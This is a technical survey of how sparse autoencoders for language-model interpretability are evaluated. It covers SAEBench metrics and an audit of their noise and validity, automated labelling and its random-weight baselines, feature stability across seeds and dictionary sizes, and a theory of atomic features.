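TPP trains a separate probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects and dentists. It then zeroes the $N$ latents that matter most to one probe, and subtracts the other probes' average drop in accuracy from that probe's drop.

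The main surprise was that Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at an L0 between 40 and 200, despite a worse trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. As dictionaries grew, most types of SAE improved on reconstruction and automated interpretability but got worse on absorption and SCR. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved on SCR and got only slightly worse on absorption. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the nested sections of the dictionary keep general concepts from splitting into narrower ones.

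Other results also did not match the ranking by trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. ReLU SAEs, which had the worst trade-off, did about as well as the others on unlearning. With 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, they were the best at detecting a concept from a single latent. No L0 was best on every measure. Low values often helped interpretability, while high ones improved reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise.

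SAEBench concludes that better scores on proxy metrics don't reliably lead to better practical performance. Its evidence better supports the narrower claim that the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error doesn't reliably predict the other metrics, because most of those are proxies too. Only unlearning, and perhaps spurious correlation removal (SCR), is plainly a task that someone might want done for its own sake. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because so small a model represents professions and gender less clearly. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than other types.

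SAEs trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the real model, which should have raised doubts about the metric. Karvonen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because the probes were much less accurate on the random model to begin with.

### An audit of the benchmark

In May 2026 Chanin, one of the benchmark's developers, tested whether six of its metrics can distinguish a good SAE from a bad one. The metrics were automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing, one using the benchmark's original five datasets and the other, added later, using 113.

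The audit began with random noise. Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed, so any differences between the scores came from the metric. If one evaluation has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Allowing for the fact that five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about

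$$2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

before one can be 95% confident that the difference isn't noise.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.031 |
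| TPP, $N = 10$ | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. RAVEL has low noise partly because its score is the mean of two parts, one for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. Each part is about 15 times as noisy as the mean, so a run that does better on one evidently does worse on the other.

A metric can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on the synthetic data of SynthSAEBench and checked whether each metric ranked them in the same order as their true quality, measured by how closely their latents matched the true directions. This was possible for sparse probing, SCR and TPP, but not for RAVEL or automated interpretability, which need real language. He also scored four SAEs repeatedly while they trained on Gemma 2 2B, on the assumption that a good metric should improve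 with training. SCR and TPP did badly:

| | $N = 10$ | $N = 100$ | $N = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR: rank correlation with true quality | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| SCR: SAEs whose score fell during training | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| TPP: rank correlation with true quality | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP: SAEs whose score fell during training | none | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

At large $N$, SCR ranked better SAEs lower, possibly because zeroing 500 latents in an SAE that isolates gender in a few also removes much other information. SCR looks better at $N = 10$, but an SAE built from the true features still scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin changed how often the synthetic features fired and how much their strengths varied, SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, though each variation had only five trained SAEs.

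No value of $N$ passes both tests for TPP. Scores don't track true quality when $N$ is small, and they fall during training when it is large. TPP also correlated better with quality when the test used rare features that the SAEs were too small to represent, so it may measure how features mix rather than whether the SAE has found them. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either metric.

The evidence from training is weaker than the evidence from synthetic data. Training lowers the SAE's loss, and the lowest loss can involve absorption, so an SAE could become worse at isolating concepts as it trains. A score that falls during training might therefore be correct. This argument might defend TPP at large $N$, where it correlated positively with true quality, but not SCR, which failed at large $N$ even on synthetic data, where true quality was known.

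Sparse probing did better. For features that the SAEs had room to represent, its correlation with true quality was between +0.48 and +0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But at 16 latents, probing could no longer distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones, because nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their latents' average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

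The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable metric in the audit. Chanin credits the number of datasets and the way the probes are trained. With more datasets, the quirks of any one affect the average less. Each probe's regularization strength is also chosen by testing several values on held-out data, so the score depends less on an arbitrary setting. The audit didn't test these two changes separately. Its comparison with true quality used one synthetic form of probing, so the audit shows that the 113-dataset version is less noisy than the original but not that it is more valid.

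### What a useful proxy has to do

Chanin says a metric should track the truth where it is known, improve during training, give the same result when repeated, separate SAEs that differ, and rank them the same way under interchangeable settings. Separating SAEs is harder than it looks because researchers usually compare small changes to one design. When the four SAEs being trained were of very different kinds, the metrics broadly agreed on their order, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. When Chanin then trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, the average correlation was 0.08.

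He trained each of those four from three random seeds to see whether the differences would hold up. Of 34 scores, only seven clearly varied more with the setting than with the seed. They were three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that ever fire, RAVEL, and probing on 113 datasets with one or five latents. A researcher who trained each version once and compared them on any of the other 27 scores could easily pick one that would not score best with another seed.

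A proxy's score should also change when someone breaks the SAE. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The scores for automated interpretability and both versions of sparse probing stayed practically the same, because they depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP dropped to about zero. So the two metrics that Chanin rejects can detect a useless decoder that the best metric in the audit misses. Anyone who plans to steer a model with a latent's direction also needs a test of the decoder.

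These results weaken the case for Matryoshka SAEs but don't eliminate it. Karvonen and colleagues used $N = 20$ for their main SCR and TPP results. The smallest reliable difference in TPP at that setting is about 0.06, again more than the average score, so the lead on TPP is weak evidence. SCR still correlated positively with true quality at $N = 20$, and the Matryoshka SAEs' lead of 30–40% was larger than the noise from repeated evaluations. However, SCR's other failures make it hard to rely on. The remaining metrics are RAVEL, sparse probing and absorption. Chanin didn't audit the absorption metric, which measures the specific fault that Matryoshka training was meant to reduce.

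Reconstruction error is by far the most precise measure. In the comparison of different kinds of SAE, the spread between them was 14 times the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next, compared with 5 to 7 times for probing on 113 datasets and about 2 times for automated interpretability. That precision probably helps explain why researchers kept optimising it. But reconstruction error can favour a different SAE from the one favoured by the best of the other metrics. Among the four Matryoshka settings, the one that sampled a single nested section at each training step had the lowest reconstruction error with all three seeds, while the one that sampled two had the best score for probing with five latents, also with all three seeds. Gemma has no known set of correct features that could settle which setting is better.

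## Interpretability scores and the random baselines that match them

To use a latent, a person needs to know what it represents, which reconstruction error doesn't measure. That requires a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge", and some reason to trust it. Language models now usually supply both, because a million latents are too many for people to label and check by hand.

### Writing the label

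People and language models label a latent in much the same way. They collect passages on which it fires, check which tokens activate it, and describe what the passages have in common. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a cheaper version for SAEs in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They recorded when each latent fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, then showed the open model Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, with the activating tokens marked. For a latent that fired on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", Llama wrote a label about movement or change, often a return. Labelling a million latents this way costs about $200.

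Labels based on the passages that activate a feature most strongly tend to be concise and specific, but they often fail to describe the passages that activate it weakly. Labels based on the whole range of activations can be too vague to mean much. A researcher who both writes and scores a label using only the strongest activations won't notice that it is too narrow.

### Scoring the label

The original method, simulation, is the one that Cunningham and colleagues used on Pythia. A second language model guesses from the label how strongly the latent fires on each token, on a scale up to 10, and the score is the correlation between the guesses $\hat a_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

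$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}.$$

Detection is simpler. The scoring model is given a set of passages and uses the label to predict which ones activate the latent. If half of them do, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the latent activates on them. With Llama as the scorer, Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring 100,000 latents at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted the text. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

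All of these scores tend to be too high for labels that are too broad. In an earlier report on the same project, EleutherAI, the research group behind it, gave the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the detection test has 50 activating passages, half with each word, and 50 random ones. The label "stop after don't" misses 25 passages and scores 75%. The label "the word stop" catches all 50 and wrongly includes few of the random passages, because few of them contain "stop". It therefore scores close to 100%, as does the correct label. But if nine in ten uses of "stop" follow some other word, anyone who uses the broad label to predict that the latent will fire on "stop" will be wrong nine times in ten. EleutherAI suggested making the test harder by drawing the non-activating passages from text that activates similar latents.

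A balanced test also overstates how useful labels are for searching ordinary text. If a latent fires on one passage in a thousand, and its label is right for 90% of activating passages and 90% of the others, then fewer than 1% of the passages that match the label activate the latent.

### Sensitivity and use

A high score mainly shows that the label fits the text on which the latent fires. It does not establish that the latent fires wherever the concept is present, or that the language model uses the latent for anything.

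Detection could expose a latent that misses half of the passages containing its concept, because the scoring model would wrongly predict that the latent activates on the missed passages. But a test rarely includes these passages. If the concept occurs in one passage in 1,000, about one random passage in 2,000 contains the concept without activating the latent, so a test with 50 random passages has only a 2.5% chance of including one.

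Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured these misses without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a latent and asked it for ten new, similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of those, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on at most a fifth. If every latent had a true sensitivity of 0.9 and the ten passages were independent, we would expect only about two of the 1,347 to fire on half or fewer by chance.

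The new passages might have been poor imitations, so people compared them with the originals without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 for those with a million. It also fell with size in all seven types of SAE that Tian and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka. Larger dictionaries can therefore have better labels but less sensitive latents. These figures probably overstate the sensitivity of the large SAEs, because the study left out rare latents and those that often stopped firing when the team shortened their examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs and 51% in the smaller ones.

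Researchers have to change a latent to find out whether it affects what the model writes. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the text that activates it has no simple description. Its detection score is only 0.6. For such latents they proposed intervention scoring, in which a language model reads text written with and without the latent boosted. The score is how much more probability this language model gives the label after reading the boosted text. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this measure on average, so discarding latents with poor labels may remove some that have a clear effect on the output.

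### Averages that hide the busiest latents

Researchers usually rate a whole SAE by averaging the scores of a random sample of its latents. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an SAE that would score very well on this measure while explaining almost nothing. Most of its latents are easy to label because each responds to one particular pair of adjacent words. The rest fire on every token and do all the reconstruction.

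Gemma 2 2B has activations of 2,304 dimensions, so 2,304 dense latents are enough to copy an activation exactly, one number each, if a large bias keeps them all above zero. Give the SAE 73,728 latents in total, and suppose that the word-pair latents score 1 and the dense ones 0.5, which is chance. The plain average is

$$\frac{71{,}424 \times 1 + 2{,}304 \times 0.5}{73{,}728} \approx 0.98.$$

Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by the share of tokens $p_i$ on which it fires:

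$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

The weighted score divides by L0, so it averages over firings instead of over latents. All 2,304 dense latents fire on each token, along with at most one word-pair latent, so the weighted score is about 0.50.

An L0 of 2,305 would make the problem with this SAE obvious, but a milder version would be harder to spot. Suppose L0 is 100, which looks normal, and 40 of those firings come from latents that are always on and have no clear meaning. With the same scores as before, the plain average is above 0.999, while the weighted average is 0.80.

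Real SAEs have some of this problem. Smith and colleagues trained several types of SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B and found that the most frequently active latents were the hardest to interpret. Weighted average interpretability fell for most types as L0 rose, while the unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. JumpReLU SAEs with an added penalty on frequent latents tended to beat ordinary JumpReLU SAEs on the weighted score, though the team worried that the penalty might just split each hard-to-interpret latent into several rarer ones. If those were as hard to interpret as the original, the weighted score would stay the same, so either the latents improved or rarer latents are easier to label.

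Weighting latents by how often they fire makes the average score almost useless for judging latents that represent rare behaviour. In an SAE with an L0 of 100, a latent that fires on one token in a million gets a hundred-millionth of the total weight.

### Language models with random weights

If a high score means that an SAE has found something a language model learned, an SAE trained on a model that has learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations, and computed fuzzing scores for 100 latents from each SAE. They also tested Pythia before any training, with similar results.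 As a control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token in the model's input, with fresh noise.

| Embeddings | Other weights | Fuzzing score, largest model | Variety of tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained | trained | high | grows in later layers |
| trained | random | similar | low |
| random but fixed | random | similar | low |
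| fresh noise each time | trained | near chance | high in every layer |

The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores. In the smallest model, the random versions scored worse, which may be why Bricken and colleagues saw a clear difference when they shuffled the weights of a one-layer transformer. Heap and colleagues got similar results in the two models where they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text.

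One reply is that a random network inherits structure from the text. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, a sum of new directions with the same sparse coefficients. The noise control supports this explanation, since the scores fall to chance when a token no longer has the same vector each time it appears. But inheritance may not fully explain the scores. When Heap and colleagues passed structureless Gaussian noise through a small random network, the output was nearly as easy to describe sparsely as the output from sparse data. Either way, the SAE may be describing the random network correctly, in which case a high score can't show that the network learned anything.

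Another reply is that latents from random models are less abstract. Heap and colleagues tested this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If a share $q_t$ of it falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t,$$

which is 0 for a latent that fires on a single token and 2 for one that fires equally on four. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer. In random models it stayed low, and the latents with higher entropy tended to have worse labels. Only the trained models had latents with both high entropy and good labels, so this reply holds up. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, however. It is high for the noise control, whose latents make no sense, and zero for a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't", which has to take account of context.

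The labels can also hide the difference between trained and random models. In a model with random weights, one latent fires on the word "small" in all three of its strongest examples, but its label describes adjectives of size in general. Few random passages contain "large" or "tiny", so a detection test would hardly penalise the label for being too broad.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model intact, froze either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at random values, and trained the rest of the SAE. In a less restrictive version, the decoder's columns could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 latents from each SAE and scored them with a detection test that used 50 activating passages and 50 others.

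On Gemma 2 2B, a normal BatchTopK SAE scored 0.90 and the softly frozen one scored 0.88. That gap is barely larger than the noise Chanin found in a similar score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variance in such scores to pipeline choices. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

This last result matters more than the near-tie. Chanin found by shuffling a decoder that the interpretability score depends only on when latents fire, which the encoder controls. The softly frozen SAE had a fully trained encoder, so its score of 0.88 doesn't show that latents with random firing patterns are as interpretable as trained ones.

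A minimum cosine of 0.8 is also a looser limit than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting directions lying that close to a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. But a column can end up at $0.8u + 0.6v$, where $u$ is its starting direction and $v$ is any direction perpendicular to it. It can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with almost any feature, while a random direction in this space typically has a cosine of about 0.02. Their own results with tighter limits suggest that this freedom matters:

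| SAE | Highest cosine with a feature perpendicular to the start | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder frozen | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Cosine with start at least 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| At least 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| At least 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fully trained | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Encoder frozen | 1 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

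Variance explained and scores on RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be changed without disturbing others, both rise sharply once the columns can move a little. The softly frozen SAE's success on these two measures is therefore weak evidence that random directions are good enough.

The claim that the baselines match normal SAEs is also too strong in other ways. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the normal SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing, and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three training runs, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons doesn't show that the baselines did equally well. On Llama and the later Gemma layer, even the normal SAEs scored 0.51–0.53 on RAVEL. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to change the intended fact but leave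 the others alone.

Probing is the test that most favors the baselines. Guessing scores 0.50 and the normal SAE scores 0.72, and the SAE with a frozen encoder closes about three-fifths of that gap. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any given concept by chance. Only the remaining two-fifths of the gap can count as evidence of what the normal SAE's encoder learned.

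## Whether different autoencoders find the same features

Researchers can train an SAE twice on the same activations, changing only the random initialization, and check whether the latents match. This test doesn't require ground truth or written labels.

If activations are sparse sums of a fixed set of directions, and training finds those directions, then two SAEs must have similar latents because both approximate the same directions. If two latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the same true direction, their cosine similarity with each other is at least $2 \times 0.93^2 - 1 \approx 0.73$.

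SAEs that agree with each other can still be wrong, because they can all make the same mistake. In the hedging example with a single latent, the error is lowest at $f_1 + 0.2f_2$, so every well-trained SAE would learn that same wrong direction. Principal component analysis also gives the same directions every time on the same data, but those directions need not be the model's features. Agreement can also come from the set-up. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to Google DeepMind, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so matches between SAEs on neighbouring layers may partly reflect their common starting point.

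Disagreement between SAEs doesn't settle whether true features exist either. Even if they do, each SAE might have room for only some of them, or training might get stuck before finding them.

### Changing the random seed

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair latents one to one across the two SAEs in a way that maximizes total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents passed. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

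Random directions in spaces this large practically never reach a cosine of 0.7, so a 30% match rate is far above chance. Still, more than half of the latents in each dictionary depended on the seed. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 in a detection test. The latent paired with it in the other SAE has a similarity of only 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer words. Someone who searched only the second SAE could wrongly conclude that Pythia doesn't represent these citations.

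Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. ReLU and gated SAEs agreed more than TopK SAEs did, but it is hard to treat agreement as a measure of whether SAEs have found the true features. When Korznikov and colleagues made all features equally frequent in synthetic data, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so two TopK runs would have agreed almost completely. Yet on language models, TopK is one of the less stable types. Either real activations lack whatever made TopK succeed on the synthetic data, or ReLU SAEs agree for some reason other than having found the true features.

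Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents reappear across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a similar decoder column. On average, about 75% did, but few latents were close to that average. Most reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

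The unstable latents seem to matter less. They fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. This removed about 1.6 times as many firings but did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The labels for unstable latents also mentioned a substring more often, in 39% of cases compared with 11% for stable latents.

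Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents are often different ways of dividing up the same region of activation space. Individual directions change with the seed, but the space they jointly span is much the same from run to run. That space has an effective dimension of roughly 450–500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable latents, so knowing that an unstable latent lies in it doesn't narrow down its direction much.

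### Changing the size of the dictionary

Feature splitting is a second way SAEs disagree. Bricken and colleagues found that a larger SAE replaced one latent for base64 text with three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. If splitting never stopped, no dictionary size would be the right one. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether it stops in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

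To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a large SAE into a small one, a procedure they call stitching. Reconstruction improves if the new latent carries information that the small SAE lacks, and gets worse if it repeats something already there, because the SAE then adds the same thing twice. In GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, inserted latents tended to improve reconstruction when their cosine similarity to every latent in the small SAE was below about 0.7. The researchers call these latents novel. Latents above that threshold tended to worsen reconstruction unless the researchers also removed the similar latents from the small SAE.

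Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 were novel. One fires on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the small SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. When this latent was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 in the small SAE and by 0.29 in the large one. So the small SAE was missing whole concepts as well as finer distinctions.

Some latents in the larger SAE resembled several latents in the smaller one at once, because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active at a time. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, but with nine latents, one for each combination, only one has to be active. A larger dictionary therefore has room to replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square", which is sparser but adds no new information.

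Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder columns of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each column. The column for Albert Einstein decomposed into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

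This is good evidence that many latents share meaningful components, but weaker evidence that they have no atomic part, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns. The Einstein latent could consist of "scientist", "German" and a direction specific to Einstein, which a dictionary of 2,304 entries is too small to include.

### Features that are not single directions

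Seeds could also disagree because some concepts have no single direction to find. Leask and colleagues cite a finding by Joshua Engels and others from 2024, in which a cluster of GPT-2 SAE latents reconstructs the days of the week as a circle. If day $d$ sits at

$$\left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\right),$$

then Sunday is next to Monday, which a single line can't achieve. An SAE can still cover the circle, but since its latents can't be negative, it needs at least three arrows. For a property that runs evenly around the circle, such as the time of day, one could rotate all three arrows together without changing the reconstruction error or the sparsity penalty. The seed then decides where they point.

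Circles alone can't explain much of the measured disagreement, though. The matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, allows an angle of up to about 45.6 degrees. If two SAEs each cover a circle with three evenly spaced directions, rotated at random, the directions match about three-quarters of the time. With four directions each, they always match. The unmatched latents would have to come mainly from concepts that span more than two dimensions, or from some other cause.

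### The case for atomic features

In October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if true features exist, we should expect the variation seen between SAEs. They assume a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a sum of at most $K$ atoms from a fixed list, and the atoms' directions differ enough to identify which atoms are present. They prove that if the inputs cover the combinations of atoms richly enough, no other dictionary of the same size describes the activations exactly with $K$ active units. A smaller dictionary that described them exactly would need at least $2K$ active units for some inputs.

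Their main result concerns SAEs that are too small to hold every atom. Let $p_i$ be how often the $i$th most common atom is present. An SAE with $m$ latents, the right sparsity and a nearly optimal loss recovers that atom if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. The sum on the right is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit. It shrinks as the dictionary grows, so the SAE recovers the most common atoms first, keeps them, and adds rarer ones.

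Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are better than a single word for the pair. The single word would be convenient, but describing a tree alone would then take two words, the word for the pair and another for "no pavement". The argument requires that any two features sometimes occur apart, and the team extends it to hierarchies, where a child feature never occurs without its parent.

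They tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, while principal components from the same collections usually shared none, and never more than 15%.

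The theory also makes a more surprising prediction, that general features lost to splitting should return in larger dictionaries. A small dictionary has one latent for a whole family of concepts. A medium one has a latent for each parent-and-child combination, so no latent covers the family. A large one has room for the parent and the children separately. Peng and colleagues found this pattern for text beginning with "a", measured by how often the best latent for that letter fires:

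| Latents in the SAE | "ah…" | "ab…" | "ap…" | "as…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

This is the strongest evidence yet against the claim that SAEs only divide concepts more finely. But the largest SAEs also had four times as many active latents as the smallest, 128 instead of 32. When the team gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip in the middle disappeared. Too few active latents may have caused the splitting, in which case a better L0 would fix it, rather than a bigger dictionary.

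The theorem also guarantees recovery of far fewer atoms than simulated SAEs recovered, so the theory might be right for reasons that the proof doesn't yet capture. If frequencies fall as $i^{-\alpha}$, the guaranteed number grows as $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. For $\alpha = 2$ and $m = 131{,}072$ latents, that is about 360, up to a constant. Under Zipf's law, where $\alpha = 1$, the guaranteed number hardly grows until the dictionary is almost large enough for every atom.

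### Whether this carries over to language-model activations

An embedding model condenses a whole text into one vector for tasks such as search. An activation in a language model belongs to a single token and also holds information the model uses to predict the next one. Peng and colleagues say residual streams would be a natural next test.

Existing results on language models partly fit the theory. The novel latents that Leask and colleagues found could be the next atoms on the list. The low agreement between seeds doesn't refute the theory, which predicts a growing number of shared latents, not a constant share. Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of 32,768 latents were shared in one case (about 14,000) and 30% of 131,000 in another (about 39,000), although the two figures come from different models.

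Absorption is harder to reconcile. Chanin and colleagues found more of it in the larger dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Peng and colleagues would attribute this to an L0 that was too low, but a higher L0 in Gemma made the latents fire on too many wrong words.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, another study from October 2026, tested the effect of training data on language-model activations directly. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

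| Training tokens | ReLU: same partner for encoder and decoder | ReLU: shared | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

With 5 million tokens, the BatchTopK SAEs came close to the reference on reconstruction, even though the one in the table shared only 2% of its latents with the reference. Two SAEs can evidently reconstruct almost equally well with mostly different latents. Having the same partner is also weak evidence that two latents represent the same feature unless their cosine similarity is high. One moderately similar pair matched a latent for medical words, particularly about cancer, with a latent for mathematical expressions and code.

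The steady rise gives some support to the view that SAEs are converging on a common set of features. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge to the same latents, but only by assuming that the training loss has a single best solution and that training finds it. Peng and colleagues derive the first assumption from the linear representation hypothesis, but neither paper shows that a language model satisfies it.

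The percentages may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 latents, that would almost never happen unless both runs started from the same random weights.

### The case for reading neurons directly

A learned dictionary might be unnecessary if the model's own units are readable. The relevant units are the neurons inside each MLP, not the coordinates of the residual stream. An MLP's output is

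$$\sum_i a_i w_i,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a fixed vector. This has the same form as an SAE's decoder, except that the model learned the dictionary itself. Each trained model has only one, so the choice of SAE seed or dictionary size doesn't arise.

Researchers stopped using neurons as their units of analysis because so many looked polysemantic. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, that researchers had misread the evidence. He had helped find the image-model circuit that first suggested superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that no later part of the network recovers the car signal from that combination. When he retrained the same kind of model with ordinary architectural improvements, 99–100% of the neurons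 in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, counted separately) have one main job, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turn out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls his essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single thing.

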